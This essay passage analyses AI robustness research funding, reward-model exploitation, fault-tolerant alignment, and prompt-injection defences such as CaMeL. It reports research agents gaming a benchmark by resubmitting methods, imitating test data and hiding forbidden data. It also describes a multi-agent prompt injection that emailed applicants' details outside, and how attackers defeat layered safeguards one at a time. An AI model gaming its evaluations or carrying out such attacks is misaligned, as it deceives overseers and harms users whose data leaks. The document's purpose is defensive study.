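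The −41.8% correlation for pixel attacks is even harder to interpret. All the classifiers in that comparison came from collections of adversarially trained models, and most used one of four network designs, each trained repeatedly against attacks of different strengths. Stronger adversarial training tends to lower ordinary accuracy and raise accuracy under attack, so the negative correlation may reflect only differences in training strength.

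The models in the study are also old, the most capable being Mixtral 8x22B and Llama 3 70B, and the main analysis excluded closed models. Gray Swan's two competitions tested newer models and found correlations of about 31% between robustness and science scores, which is low by Ren and colleagues' standard but positive.

A low correlation between capability and scores on a robustness benchmark shows only that capability isn't solving the problem, not whether research will. The low correlation alone is not a good reason to fund a project, since a benchmark that gave random scores would also be uncorrelated with capability.

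### Will companies pay for it?

Even if scale doesn't make AI robust, companies may fund the necessary research. In 2023, FAR.AI's researchers noted that vulnerable AI systems weren't yet costing most people much money, which was one reason they expected spending on robustness to grow. Developers already pay for classifiers and outside testing.

Hendrycks and colleagues doubted that commercial pressure would be enough to make AI robust. They compared AI developers with Boeing, which took shortcuts on the 737 MAX to keep up with a competitor. Two of the planes crashed within five months, killing 346 people. Regulators usually act only after such disasters, and companies can lobby against regulation or warn of losing to foreign rivals.

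Public pressure, the fear of regulation and developers' own concerns seem to influence which protections companies work on, as well as sales. In the UK institute's comparison within a single model, protection against biological misuse was far stronger than protection against prompt injection, which can expose a customer's email. If companies put their customers first and neglected harm to outsiders, we would expect them to work harder on prompt injection.

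Companies are more likely to underfund work whose benefits they can't keep for themselves. Independent testing is an example, because it may embarrass the company that pays for it. Rando and colleagues worry that companies increasingly rely on complicated, secret defences, which can protect users but which outside researchers can't study properly or learn from. Grants for public methods and tests are less likely to duplicate what companies would do anyway.

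### Could AI systems do the research?

If AI systems can do robustness research cheaply, a grant for human researchers today may buy work that would soon cost far less. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested whether AI systems can do this, working at Anthropic on ten kinds of failure, including jailbreaks and prompt injection.

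For each failure, five copies of an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and used it to train a small model for about 30 minutes on one H200 chip. A separate program scored the result, and the agents shared their findings before trying again. They couldn't copy answers from a stronger model or train on the test questions. The researchers also rejected methods that significantly reduced general capability.

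The score for each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

$$\text{closed}=\frac{\text{score}-\text{baseline}}{1-\text{baseline}}$$

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares across three to five benchmarks. The jailbreak benchmarks used an added string, a role-play persona and a reworded request.

The agents made progress on all ten failures. In each case, their top-ranked method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. In conversations with an automated auditor, the trained models did better in almost every test.

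Chen and colleagues also asked 28 safety researchers for ideas on seven of the failures and gave them up to eight hours each. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Starting the agents from a human idea didn't help. Each agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, so five agents running for 48 hours cost at most about $960, excluding the chips. Eight hours of a human researcher's time cost $1,200.

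Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favours the agents. The people submitted an idea once and couldn't revise it, while each automated winner was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, some of which would have scored well by luck.

The study is encouraging for average performance on known attacks, but it provides little evidence about worst-case robustness. The jailbreak benchmarks weren't adapted to the new defences, and the auditor wasn't an expert trying to break one particular method. Suppose a method closes 90% of the gap on two attacks and 10% on a third. Its geometric mean is 43%, lower than the ordinary average of 63%, but both figures overstate its protection against an attacker who uses the third attack every time.

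The researchers also detected cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 agent runs and excluded those runs. Some agents resubmitted the same method to get a higher score by chance, while others built training data to imitate the benchmark or hid their use of forbidden data. Such cheating would be especially damaging in robustness research, where many published defences have looked good only because the tests were weak.

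A better test would pair these agents with automated attackers and let the attackers respond to each new defence. If that worked, people would be most useful designing the attacks and checking the results. But attackers could also use such agents.

### Will a solution arrive in time?

Even if companies or AI systems eventually solve robustness, the solution may come too late for the systems that need it. FAR.AI's researchers were particularly concerned about the AI models that will help to train the first transformative AI. Those models must resist exploitation before there is a transformative AI that could invent a defence for them.

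This favours early research even if one expects robustness to become easier later, but it doesn't favour every early project. A method that works only on today's small models may be useless by the time it is needed, whereas a good test or a method that improves with scale could stay useful for much longer.

### What a grant is worth

The chance that scale solves the problem can be put into a simple calculation. Let B be the value of solving robustness in time and p the probability that scale does so unaided. If scale fails, let q be the probability that companies or AI researchers succeed without the grant. If they fail too, the grant has a probability Δ of making the difference. Its expected value is then

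$$V=B\,(1-p)\,(1-q)\,\Delta$$

The table applies this to a $1 million grant. All the inputs are invented for illustration, with B set to $10 billion and Δ to 0.1%.

| Chance that scale solves it (p) | Value if q = 50% | Value if q = 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $4.5 million | $0.9 million |
| 50% | $2.5 million | $0.5 million |
| 80% | $1.0 million | $0.2 million |
| 90% | $0.5 million | $0.1 million |
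| 99% | $0.05 million | $0.01 million |

If others have a 50% chance of success, the grant is worth more than it costs as long as p is below 80%. Raising p from 10% to 50% cuts the grant's value by less than half, so two people can disagree widely about scale and still make the same decision. Confidence in scale matters much more near the top of the range, where raising p from 90% to 99% cuts the value tenfold, but the evidence from image classifiers, Go programs and language models doesn't come close to justifying 99%.

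Tractability is probably the bigger source of disagreement. Nobody knows whether Δ for a typical grant is 1% or 0.001%, and the answer varies a thousandfold across that range. FAR.AI's researchers gave an 80% chance that robustness would still be unsolved when transformative AI arrived. Substituting that 80% for (1 − p)(1 − q) makes the grant in the example worth $8 million. The researchers' lack of enthusiasm for the field must therefore reflect a low estimate of what extra work would achieve, rather than faith in scale.

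The formula also treats scale and research as alternatives, which isn't always right. Larger language models needed fewer adversarial training examples to become robust, so a better training method could become more valuable as models grow. p and Δ may also be linked. If scale fails because the problem is extremely hard, a grant is less likely to succeed too.

Research that narrows down p can be worth funding because it helps funders choose other grants. Suppose a funder has $10 million and thinks p is equally likely to be 10% or 90%. With q at 50%, robustness grants return $4.50 per dollar if p is 10% and $0.50 if p is 90%, or $2.50 on average. If another field reliably returns $2 per dollar, the funder should choose robustness and expect $25 million of value. A funder who could learn p before choosing would fund robustness only if p was 10%, and would expect $32.5 million. Knowing p would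 therefore be worth up to $7.5 million, which could pay for a careful comparison of small and large models with and without the same safety training.

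## Safety plans that tolerate exploitable components

A developer writing a safety plan has to assume either that AI systems will resist attacks by the time they become dangerous or that they won't. If they will, the developer can rely on one AI to supervise another. Otherwise, the plan has to keep working even after an attack on one of its parts succeeds.

### What each outcome requires

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* examines three cases, in which researchers solve adversarial robustness before transformative AI, after it, or never.

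Safety would be easiest if robustness were solved early. Even if the solution came gradually and only just in time, the vulnerable systems would mostly do work that people can still judge, so inspecting the results might reveal an exploit. People could still miss a rare or subtle one, such as a model disguising a single circuit in a large network.

If the solution comes later, developers have to protect systems that are almost transformative but still vulnerable. They can keep outsiders away by training on a network with no outside connection, or by giving access to only a short list of users. Neither measure protects helper systems, the AI models that train or check the main system, from the main system itself, because they have to interact with it to do their job. Developers could limit what the main system learns about its helpers, but this is a weak defence because people have often broken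 AI systems without seeing their inner workings.

If nobody ever solves robustness, a hostile state or another AI could trick even a well-meaning AI into doing harm. Systems that can all exploit one another might hold back for fear of retaliation, as nuclear powers do. FAR.AI's researchers think this would be less stable than nuclear deterrence, because victims of a cyberattack often can't tell who attacked them, and far more actors can take part. AI systems might instead agree not to attack one another. Or one might get far enough ahead to defend itself against the rest, but that would concentrate power dangerously.

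### How training can exploit a reward model

Chatbot training shows how a helper can fail without an outside attacker. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains the main model to earn high scores from a reward model, which predicts people's preferences. This takes far fewer human ratings than having people judge every answer, but it also turns training into a search for the reward model's mistakes. If gibberish scores well, training favours gibberish. The FAR.AI essay cites a 2020 study by Stiennon and colleagues in which reward models gave gibberish high scores.

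Ordinary tests can easily miss this because a reward model may agree with people about nearly all typical answers, but training makes the main model's answers less typical. People can make the same kind of mistake. In one experiment, a robot learned to look as if it had grasped an object when it hadn't.

FAR.AI's researchers used their own judgement to rate five approaches on the main system's ability and incentive to exploit its helper.

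| Approach | Ability to exploit helper | Incentive | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on a learned reward model, such as RLHF | Medium | High | High |
| Scalable oversight (AI helps people judge work too complex for them) | Medium | High | High |
| Imitating human examples | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Iterated distillation and amplification | High | Low | Medium |
| Auditing tools that test or inspect a model | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

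The main system has the strongest incentive to fool the helper when it is trained on the helper's score. A system trained to imitate a fixed set of examples gains little by fooling anyone, but it usually can't do much better than the people who provided the examples.

In iterated distillation and amplification, a model tackles hard questions by giving simpler ones to copies of itself, then learns from the combined answers. It has no incentive to confuse its copies, but it has detailed information about their weaknesses, and one bad answer could affect everything that depends on it.

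Auditing tools are safer because they don't provide the training signal, but repeated use weakens them. If an expensive model fails a check, the company will probably adjust the training and try again rather than abandon the model. Suppose a check wrongly passes a dangerous model 5% of the time. If the company tries ten versions, all still dangerous, and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%.

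FAR.AI's researchers worry that a helper system that falls for gibberish could train a much more capable system to pursue the wrong goals. They largely accept the objection that the helper itself is too incompetent to be dangerous.

### Does human feedback repair the reward model?

In the forum discussion under the essay, a commenter named Ryan argued that RLHF doesn't need a robust reward model, because developers can keep collecting human ratings during training. If the main model finds a bad answer that the reward model overrates, people will rate it badly, and the reward model will learn from the correction. The reward model therefore only has to be right about the answers the main model currently gives, not about every possible answer.

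On this view, poor robustness only means that developers need more human ratings. Ryan expected this need to shrink, because larger models learn more from each rating and companies have commercial reasons to improve the process. He also thought that if developers failed to correct the reward model, they would usually end up with a worse product rather than a dangerous one.

Adam Gleave of FAR.AI accepted much of this for ordinary RLHF, which he thought would probably work with enough human data. But he argued that the amount needed could grow exponentially. For example, suppose an answer can combine any of 30 misleading features. A reward model that learns to discount each feature separately needs about 30 corrections, but one that must be corrected on every combination needs about a billion.

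Earlier experiments offer some support to both sides. KataGo kept losing to new variations of the cyclic attack, which is closer to what Gleave feared, while larger text classifiers needed fewer adversarial examples to become robust, as Ryan would expect. Gleave also doubted that RLHF's corrections would do better than adversarial training, which targets such weaknesses directly but still leaves models vulnerable.

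Ryan mentioned direct preference optimization, a method that trains the main model on human comparisons without a separate reward model. Gleave suspected this only hides the problem, because the method starts from the same mathematical objective as RLHF.

They also disagreed about whether a temporary exploit does lasting damage. Gleave worried that later corrections might teach the model to hide bad behaviour better instead of stopping it. Ryan expected little effect on how the model behaves elsewhere. Gleave later said this point wasn't central to his view.

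The more important disagreement is about work that people can't judge. Ryan thought his argument would extend to scalable oversight, but there people may not recognise a bad answer and so may never correct it. Gleave suggested that a helper could learn to say "I don't know" about suspicious inputs and pass them to a more careful process, though detecting such inputs is an unsolved problem. Ryan's argument is convincing for tasks where people can reliably spot bad answers, and the commercial success of RLHF supports it, but it is much less reassuring about systems that outperform their supervisors.

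### Limiting what an exploit can achieve

Fault-tolerant alignment aims to produce a safe main system even if its helper systems have exploitable flaws. FAR.AI's researchers compare it to limiting a computer program's privileges so that a flaw in the program does less damage.

One method is to keep the main model close to a model that imitates people. RLHF already does this with a penalty whose strength is β, as in InstructGPT's training. Suppose one faulty kind of answer has odds of ε before training, and the reward model scores it higher than all other answers by Δ. By the same calculation as for refusals, its odds after training are

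$$\varepsilon\,e^{\Delta/\beta}$$

If ε is one in a billion and Δ/β is 10, the model still gives the faulty answer only about once in 45,000 responses. If Δ/β is 25, it gives that answer about 99% of the time. The penalty therefore protects against small errors in the reward model but can fail badly against large ones.

The essay's quantilizer draws N answers from the imitation-trained model and keeps the one with the highest score. The chance of a faulty answer is at most Nε, no matter how much the reward model overrates it. With N at 1,000 and the same ε, that chance is at most one in a million. But the system must generate 1,000 answers to use one, and it rarely finds anything much better than an imitator would produce in 1,000 tries. The essay cites results by Gao and colleagues (2022) in which this kind of selection performed about as well as reinforcement learning while staying closer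 to the original model, though large values of N take too much computation.

Developers can also change what happens after an exploit. Normally the main model keeps whatever it learned while the reward model was wrong. Gleave proposed the following procedure instead:

1. Train the main model with the current reward model.
2. Ask people to rate the results, and correct the reward model.
3. Return the main model to its state before step 1.
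4. Train it again with the corrected reward model, and repeat until people approve of the results.

This procedure can tolerate a reward model that fails against new exploits, as long as it doesn't keep failing against the same one. A large difference between the old and new versions of the main model may also reveal an exploit that people missed. But every repetition requires more training and more ratings, and the procedure still relies on people to recognise bad results eventually.

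Developers can keep helpers that don't provide a training signal, such as auditing tools, apart from the main system. The main system shouldn't be able to query these tools, and developers shouldn't train on the tools' results. Several very different tools would be safer than one, because any tool that still works can give a warning. However, attacks often carry over between models, and a capable system might attack several tools at once.

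### Agents that can survive prompt injection

Developers of AI agents need similar protection now, because an agent may read an attacker's instructions in any email or web page. In December 2025, David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK National Cyber Security Centre, set out the centre's advice in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*.

In SQL injection, an attacker types text into a web form and the site's database runs it as a command. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep commands separate from what visitors type. A language model has no such separation, because it only predicts the next token from all the text it has received. David C calls such models "inherently confusable" and thinks prompt injection may never have a complete fix.

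He advises developers to assume that an attacker can use any tool the model can use, and to limit the damage with ordinary software that doesn't depend on a language model's judgement. One simple rule is to reduce a model's privileges to those of the person whose text it is reading. An agent reading a stranger's email should therefore have no access to tools that the stranger couldn't use. If the remaining risk is still too high, a language model may be unsuitable for the task.

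This is the principle of least privilege, and it makes agents less useful. An assistant can't answer email if reading a message always takes away its ability to send one. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) recommends building agents for specific kinds of task, so that untrusted text can't trigger any action with harmful side effects. It says general-purpose agents are unlikely to provide reliable guarantees while they depend on current language models.

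CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, preserves more of an agent's usefulness by separating the user's instructions from untrusted data. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes how it works:

1. A planning model reads only the user's request and writes a short program for the task.
2. Ordinary software runs the program and calls the tools. The planning model never sees what they return.
3. A second language model, which has no tools, extracts information from untrusted text when the program needs it.
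4. The software labels each piece of data with its source and with who may read it. Before every tool call, it checks these labels against security rules and allows or blocks the call.

Suppose a user asks the agent to summarise some meeting notes and email the summary to a colleague. Instructions hidden in the notes can't add another email to the program, because the planning model wrote it without reading the notes. But if the program takes the colleague's address from the notes, an attacker might still change it, so CaMeL also needs the security rules. Neither protection ensures that the summary is true.

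*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the prompt injections in AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that use tools, while completing tasks about as well. CaMeL is harder to apply to agents that operate a computer screen, because they normally choose each click after seeing the result of the last one. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), the planning model writes a program with branches for different situations before any model reads the screen. The system stops if a separate check finds signs of an attack.

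CaMeL's protection can also disappear when agents work together. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, that was asked to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. One agent read the applicants' details from a database that contained a hidden instruction. The coordinating agent put the resulting text into its request to a messaging agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user. The messaging agent then also emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

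To fix this, Peters-Gill and colleagues had agents pass instructions and untrusted data through separate channels. On their benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and 0.0% with the separate channels. The last two rates are so close that the benchmark alone is weak evidence that separate channels help. The successful attack on the three agents is better evidence that separate channels are necessary.

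Separate channels made agents less useful, but the loss tended to be smaller with more capable models and was modest for the strongest. Capability can therefore make a secure design more practical even if it doesn't make the model itself robust.

### A safety case when safeguards only delay attackers

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. For misuse, the simplest claim would be that nobody can get dangerous help from the model. Since the UK AI Security Institute has broken every system it has tested, sometimes within minutes, a developer can't credibly claim that. It has to show that delaying attackers keeps the expected harm acceptably low:

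$$H = n\,g(T)\,(1-d)\,h$$

Here n is the number of people who would try to misuse the model in a year, and g(T) is the share who are able and willing to spend the time T that a successful attack takes. The developer stops a share d of these people before they get what they need, and the rest each cause an average harm of h.

Suppose 1,000 people would attempt an attack. If it takes 10 minutes, perhaps 60% would persist and the developer would stop 5% of those, leaving 570 successes. If it takes five hours, perhaps 5% would persist and the developer would stop half of those, leaving 25. These inputs are invented, but the example shows why delay can be valuable and why a safety case can't rest on T alone. The developer also needs evidence about who the attackers are, how quickly it can detect them, and what they could do with the answers. If the model becomes more capable, h may rise, and the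 developer has to make the safety case again.

The calculation also assumes that every attacker starts from scratch. If someone publishes a universal jailbreak, T may fall to minutes for everyone else, so the developer must be able to block new attacks quickly. If attackers take an average time a to find a new jailbreak after each fix, and the developer takes b to notice and block it, the model is vulnerable for a share of the time equal to

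$$\frac{b}{a+b}$$

If a is 30 days and b is 3 days, the share is about 9%. Halving b reduces the share as much as doubling a, so faster patching can partly make up for weaker safeguards. But an attacker who keeps a jailbreak secret may go unnoticed for months.

David C recommends logging a model's inputs, outputs and actions to notice attacks sooner. Attackers usually need several tries to refine an attack, so failed tool calls may reveal one before it succeeds. FAR.AI's researchers think it may be easier for a system to detect attacks and learn from them during use than to resist every attack in advance. However, attackers could exploit that learning by feeding the system misleading examples.

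### When safeguards fail together

Developers often combine safeguards in the hope that one will catch what another misses, an approach known as defence in depth. The chance that two safeguards both miss an attack is

$$P(\text{both miss}) = P(A\text{ misses})\times P(B\text{ misses}\mid A\text{ misses})$$

If two safeguards each miss 10% of attacks and their failures are independent, 1% of attacks get past both. If the second misses half of the attacks that the first misses, 5% get past both. If they miss exactly the same attacks, 10% get past both, and the second adds no protection.

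Even a small shared weakness limits how much adding safeguards can help. In the middle column of the next table, 1% of attacks get past every safeguard, and failures on the remaining attacks are independent. Each safeguard still misses 10% of attacks overall.

| Number of safeguards | Independent failures | 1% of attacks beat them all | Identical failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
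| 2 | 1% | 1.8% | 10% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.1% | 10% |
| 10 | 0.00000001% | 1.0% | 10% |

After the third safeguard, adding more of the same kind hardly helps. A developer would gain more from a safeguard that catches some of the attacks that get past all the others, even if it misses more attacks overall than they do.

These percentages describe a fixed mix of attacks, but an attacker can search for the ones that get through. The search is easier if the system reveals which safeguard blocked an attempt. With that information, an attacker facing two independent safeguards that each miss 10% of attacks might beat each one separately in about 10 tries and combine the solutions. That would take about 20 tries, instead of the average of 100 needed to beat both at once.

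In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) asked which alignment methods are likely to fail together. They compared seven methods against seven conditions that might make them fail, such as sudden jumps in capability or models that only pretend to share human goals.

They judged RLHF vulnerable to five of the seven conditions. They judged two related methods, training on feedback from another AI and using a weaker model to supervise a stronger one, vulnerable to all five as well. Adding either method to RLHF may therefore provide much less protection than the number of layers suggests.

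Dung and Mai were more hopeful about combining debate, in which two AIs argue before a human judge, with representation engineering, which changes the internal patterns linked to concepts such as honesty. They clearly judged only one condition to be a problem for both methods: dangerous generalisation, where a model learns good behaviour in training but acts differently elsewhere. Nobody yet knows whether debate works in practice or whether the two methods are compatible.

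Their analysis can't provide the probabilities the formula needs. For example, two methods may both be vulnerable to deception but fail against different deceptive models. The ratings are also tentative, and some are inconsistent between the table and the text. For iterated distillation and amplification, the table lists deception and collusion between AIs as no problem, but both could occur according to the text. None of the seven conditions covers the main system exploiting a helper, which could affect RLHF, AI feedback and debate at once.

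Developers can directly measure how often jailbreak safeguards fail together. They could take the attacks that beat one safeguard, let testers adapt them to the others, and report how often an attack gets past the whole system.
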